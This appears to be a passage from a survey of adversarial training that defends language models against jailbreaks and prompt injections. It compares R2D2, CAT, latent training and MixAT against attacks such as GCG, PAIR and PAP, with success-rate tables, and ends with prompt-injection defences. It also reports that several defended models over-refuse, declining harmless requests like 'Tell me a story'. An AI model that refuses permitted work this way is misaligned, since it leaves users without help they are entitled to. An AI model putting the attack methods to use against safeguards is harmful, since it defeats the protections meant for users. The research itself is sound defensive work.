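The pool greatly reduces computation, much as "free" adversarial training does by carrying perturbations over from one batch to the next. Finding one GCG prompt from scratch took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. R2D2 updated eight prompts at each of 500 training steps, so starting from scratch each time would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas the whole run took 128. However, a prompt gets only about 55 search steps on average before a reset, compared with the 500 Jain and colleagues used to build their test attack.

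GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2-trained model, which was built on Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in the benchmark. Every other attack tested also succeeded less often on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr 7B, a similar model without adversarial training. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

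The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance, but MT-Bench did not reveal a serious side effect. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the model refused requests as harmless as "Tell me a story". The harmful prompts in its training were mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It answered polite questions, including harmful ones.

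### Model size and the position of the attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how the benefits of renewing attacks during training depend on model size. They mostly used classifiers, such as spam filters, built on language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they generated 200 adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data.

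On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. More rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

Training on GCG also protected the classifiers against BEAST, a weaker search method that adds text in the same place. All the training attacks put text at the end of the input, and the classifiers were less robust when Howe and colleagues moved it. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although they ran this test only once per model. Jia and Liang's question-answering model had a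 similar weakness after training on distracting sentences that always came last.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a model of a given size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but that extrapolates well beyond the models in the experiment.

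### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over tokens by attacking the embeddings instead. Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), goes like this:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and an example of a harmful answer.
2. Change the embeddings of the request over ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the change to each token within a budget ε.
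3. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under this change.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, to keep the model useful.

This is close to PGD training on images, but step 2 pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer rather than maximizing the loss on the refusal. The budget was between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token's embedding, depending on the model.

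A second method, CAPO, does without the ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one and measures how much the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer has grown. If this growth is h, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio is about seven times what it was. Beyond that the loss rises, so training does not push the model to keep strengthening its refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues found that smaller values of β, which set a higher target, made models more robust but less useful, as did larger values of ε.

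The resulting models resisted real attack prompts, although the attacks used in training had altered only embeddings. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO training in tests on 40 harmful requests, but with so few requests, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the embedding attack gave no robustness, so the attack was essential.

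Replacing the ten steps with a single step of size ε gave similar robustness on Gemma and slightly worse usefulness. This result differs sharply from FGSM training on images at 8/255. But one-step training also works on images when the budget is small enough, and the embedding budget may be small enough too.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first to predict the second. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models.

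*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why protection carries over from embeddings to text. For a simplified transformer, it derives a bound on the error under token attacks that falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Fu and colleagues with the result that training on added token strings of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

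### Perturbing internal activations

Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of latent adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal activations at four layers, with a separate perturbation budget for each layer. PGD searches for perturbations that produce a harmful answer, and the model is trained to refuse despite them. They expected this to work better than changing the input because activations represent more abstract features, so one perturbation might have the same effect as many different prompts.

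On Llama-3-8B-instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding attacks and the fixed set of harmful requests. The average share of harmful answers fell to 1.8%, versus 6.0% with the fixed set alone. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

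Both kinds of perturbation take much less computation than R2D2, but it is unclear how much less. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes through the network, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. CAT's 780 updates at 3.2 seconds each take about 42 minutes on one GPU, roughly 1/180 of R2D2's 128 GPU-hours, though CAT also saves time by training only a small set of added weights. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as Sheshadri and colleagues' method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Counting passes exaggerates the difference because many of R2D2's passes only compute the model's output, and a GPU can process these in large batches.

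### Combining wording and embeddings

Small changes to embeddings may not cover a complete change of wording. *MixAT* (2025) therefore starts some of its embedding attacks from reworded requests, which it generates using PAP, an attack with a fixed list of persuasion strategies. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the perturbation set is

{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

A variant, DualAT, uses rewordings in some batches and embedding attacks in others but never combines them.

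The table compares versions of Zephyr 7B. The three attack columns give success rates, and "any" counts a request as a failure if at least one of seven tests produced a harmful answer. The last two columns show the share of requests the model answered for ordinary harmless requests and for XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any | Harmless answered | XSTest answered |
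|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Latent | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| PAP rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
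| MixAT + GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and training on PAP rewordings have opposite weaknesses. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, stopped them completely, but PAP still succeeded on 65% of requests. Training on PAP rewordings stopped nearly all PAP attacks, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. With either method, 77.5% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one test.

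MixAT protected much better against attacks it had not trained on. Its advantage over DualAT was larger for usefulness than for robustness. The robustness gap, between 15.0% and 22.5%, is only three requests if the test used 40, as the rounding suggests. Adding GCG to MixAT's training halved the remaining failures, but training took eight times as much computation and the model refused more safe questions.

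Over-refusal was worse on Llama-3-8B. The original model answered 98.0% of the XSTest questions, while the MixAT version answered only 40.0%. The MixAT version still answered 85% of ordinary harmless requests, so a test using only those requests would miss much of the over-refusal.

The latent row shows a version that the MixAT researchers trained themselves, and it gives a poor impression of a method that did well in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. A second version had a failure rate of 52.5% but scored 22.9% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing. The released latent-trained Llama-3 model did better, with a failure rate of 40.0%, which is an exception to *MixAT*'s claim that earlier defences fail on more than half of the requests.

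Different papers can rank the same models in opposite orders. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the R2D2 model and 10% of requests to Zephyr trained with CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the CAT model. Neither paper explains the difference, but the attack settings, the prompt format and the judge that decides what counts as harmful can all affect the results. The judge used by Mazeika and colleagues, a language model, matched human judgments on 93% of answers. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the jailbreaks their judge counted as successful were false positives.

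### Training on the parts of attacks

MixAT still relies on its rewordings being similar enough to future attacks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) try to make that more likely by looking for what different jailbreaks have in common. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. If so, a developer could collect those skills in a dictionary and train a model to resist them, instead of training on one complete attack after another.

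This resembles the malware result, in which training on three different attacks protected against a wider range of changes. The approach would still fail against a jailbreak that used a new skill. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* says that current adversarial training often fails on new jailbreaks, partly because the attacks are hard to optimise and partly because a realistic attacker's abilities are hard to define.

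### No agreed perturbation set

Training language models on attack prompts has the same min-max form as PGD training on images, and both benefit from renewed attacks. But image researchers can limit the change to each pixel to 8/255 and compare methods within that limit, while there is no accepted equivalent for prompts.

Jain and colleagues explain why limiting the size of an attack on a chatbot would make little sense. Small image perturbations are interesting because people don't notice them, but nobody checks whether a chatbot's prompts look normal, so an attacker can write anything that fits in the model's input. The paper suggests limiting the attacker's computation instead, since GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much as typical image attacks, though that limit changes whenever someone finds a faster attack.

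Embedding attacks have a budget, but it does not describe what a real attacker can do. Nobody could type most of the changes it allows. It also excludes every GCG prompt, because CAT changes the embeddings of existing tokens and GCG adds new ones. The min-max objective therefore does not guarantee CAT's resistance to GCG.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, jailbreak training also has a different goal from image training. Image training is meant to keep the prediction the same in a small region around each input, while jailbreak training is meant to prevent certain outputs for every possible input, including prompts that look nothing like the original request. It can also be unclear whether a request should be labeled harmful. Code that encrypts files is useful to both security companies and criminals, so Mazeika and colleagues tried to exclude requests with a likely legitimate use.

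Without a defined perturbation set, a low attack success rate shows only that a model resists the attacks tested. *MixAT* counts a request as a failure if any attack succeeds, which is stricter than averaging over attacks. AutoAttack does the same for images, but its attacks all search one perturbation set, whereas a list of jailbreaks can always be extended.

### Training against prompt injections

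Prompt injections are closer to the image problem in that the correct answer stays the same when the attack is added. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes two ways to train models to resist them. StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate the user's instructions from the material the model reads, and trains the model to follow only those instructions. Meta-SecAlign trains the model to prefer the correct answer over the one the attacker wants. *LocalAlign* generates new adversarial examples for this kind of training, with the aim of protecting against injections unlike those in the training data.

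Developers also train their own products against renewed attacks. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it fine-tunes Gemini on prompt injections from automated attacks, teaching the model to ignore them and carry out the user's request. In December 2025, OpenAI described using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an attacker to find injections that work on its browser agent, and then training the agent to resist them. OpenAI does not expect this to solve the problem completely. Researchers have broken most of the defences they tested by tailoring their attacks to each one. These defences included models trained against jailbreaks and prompt injections.
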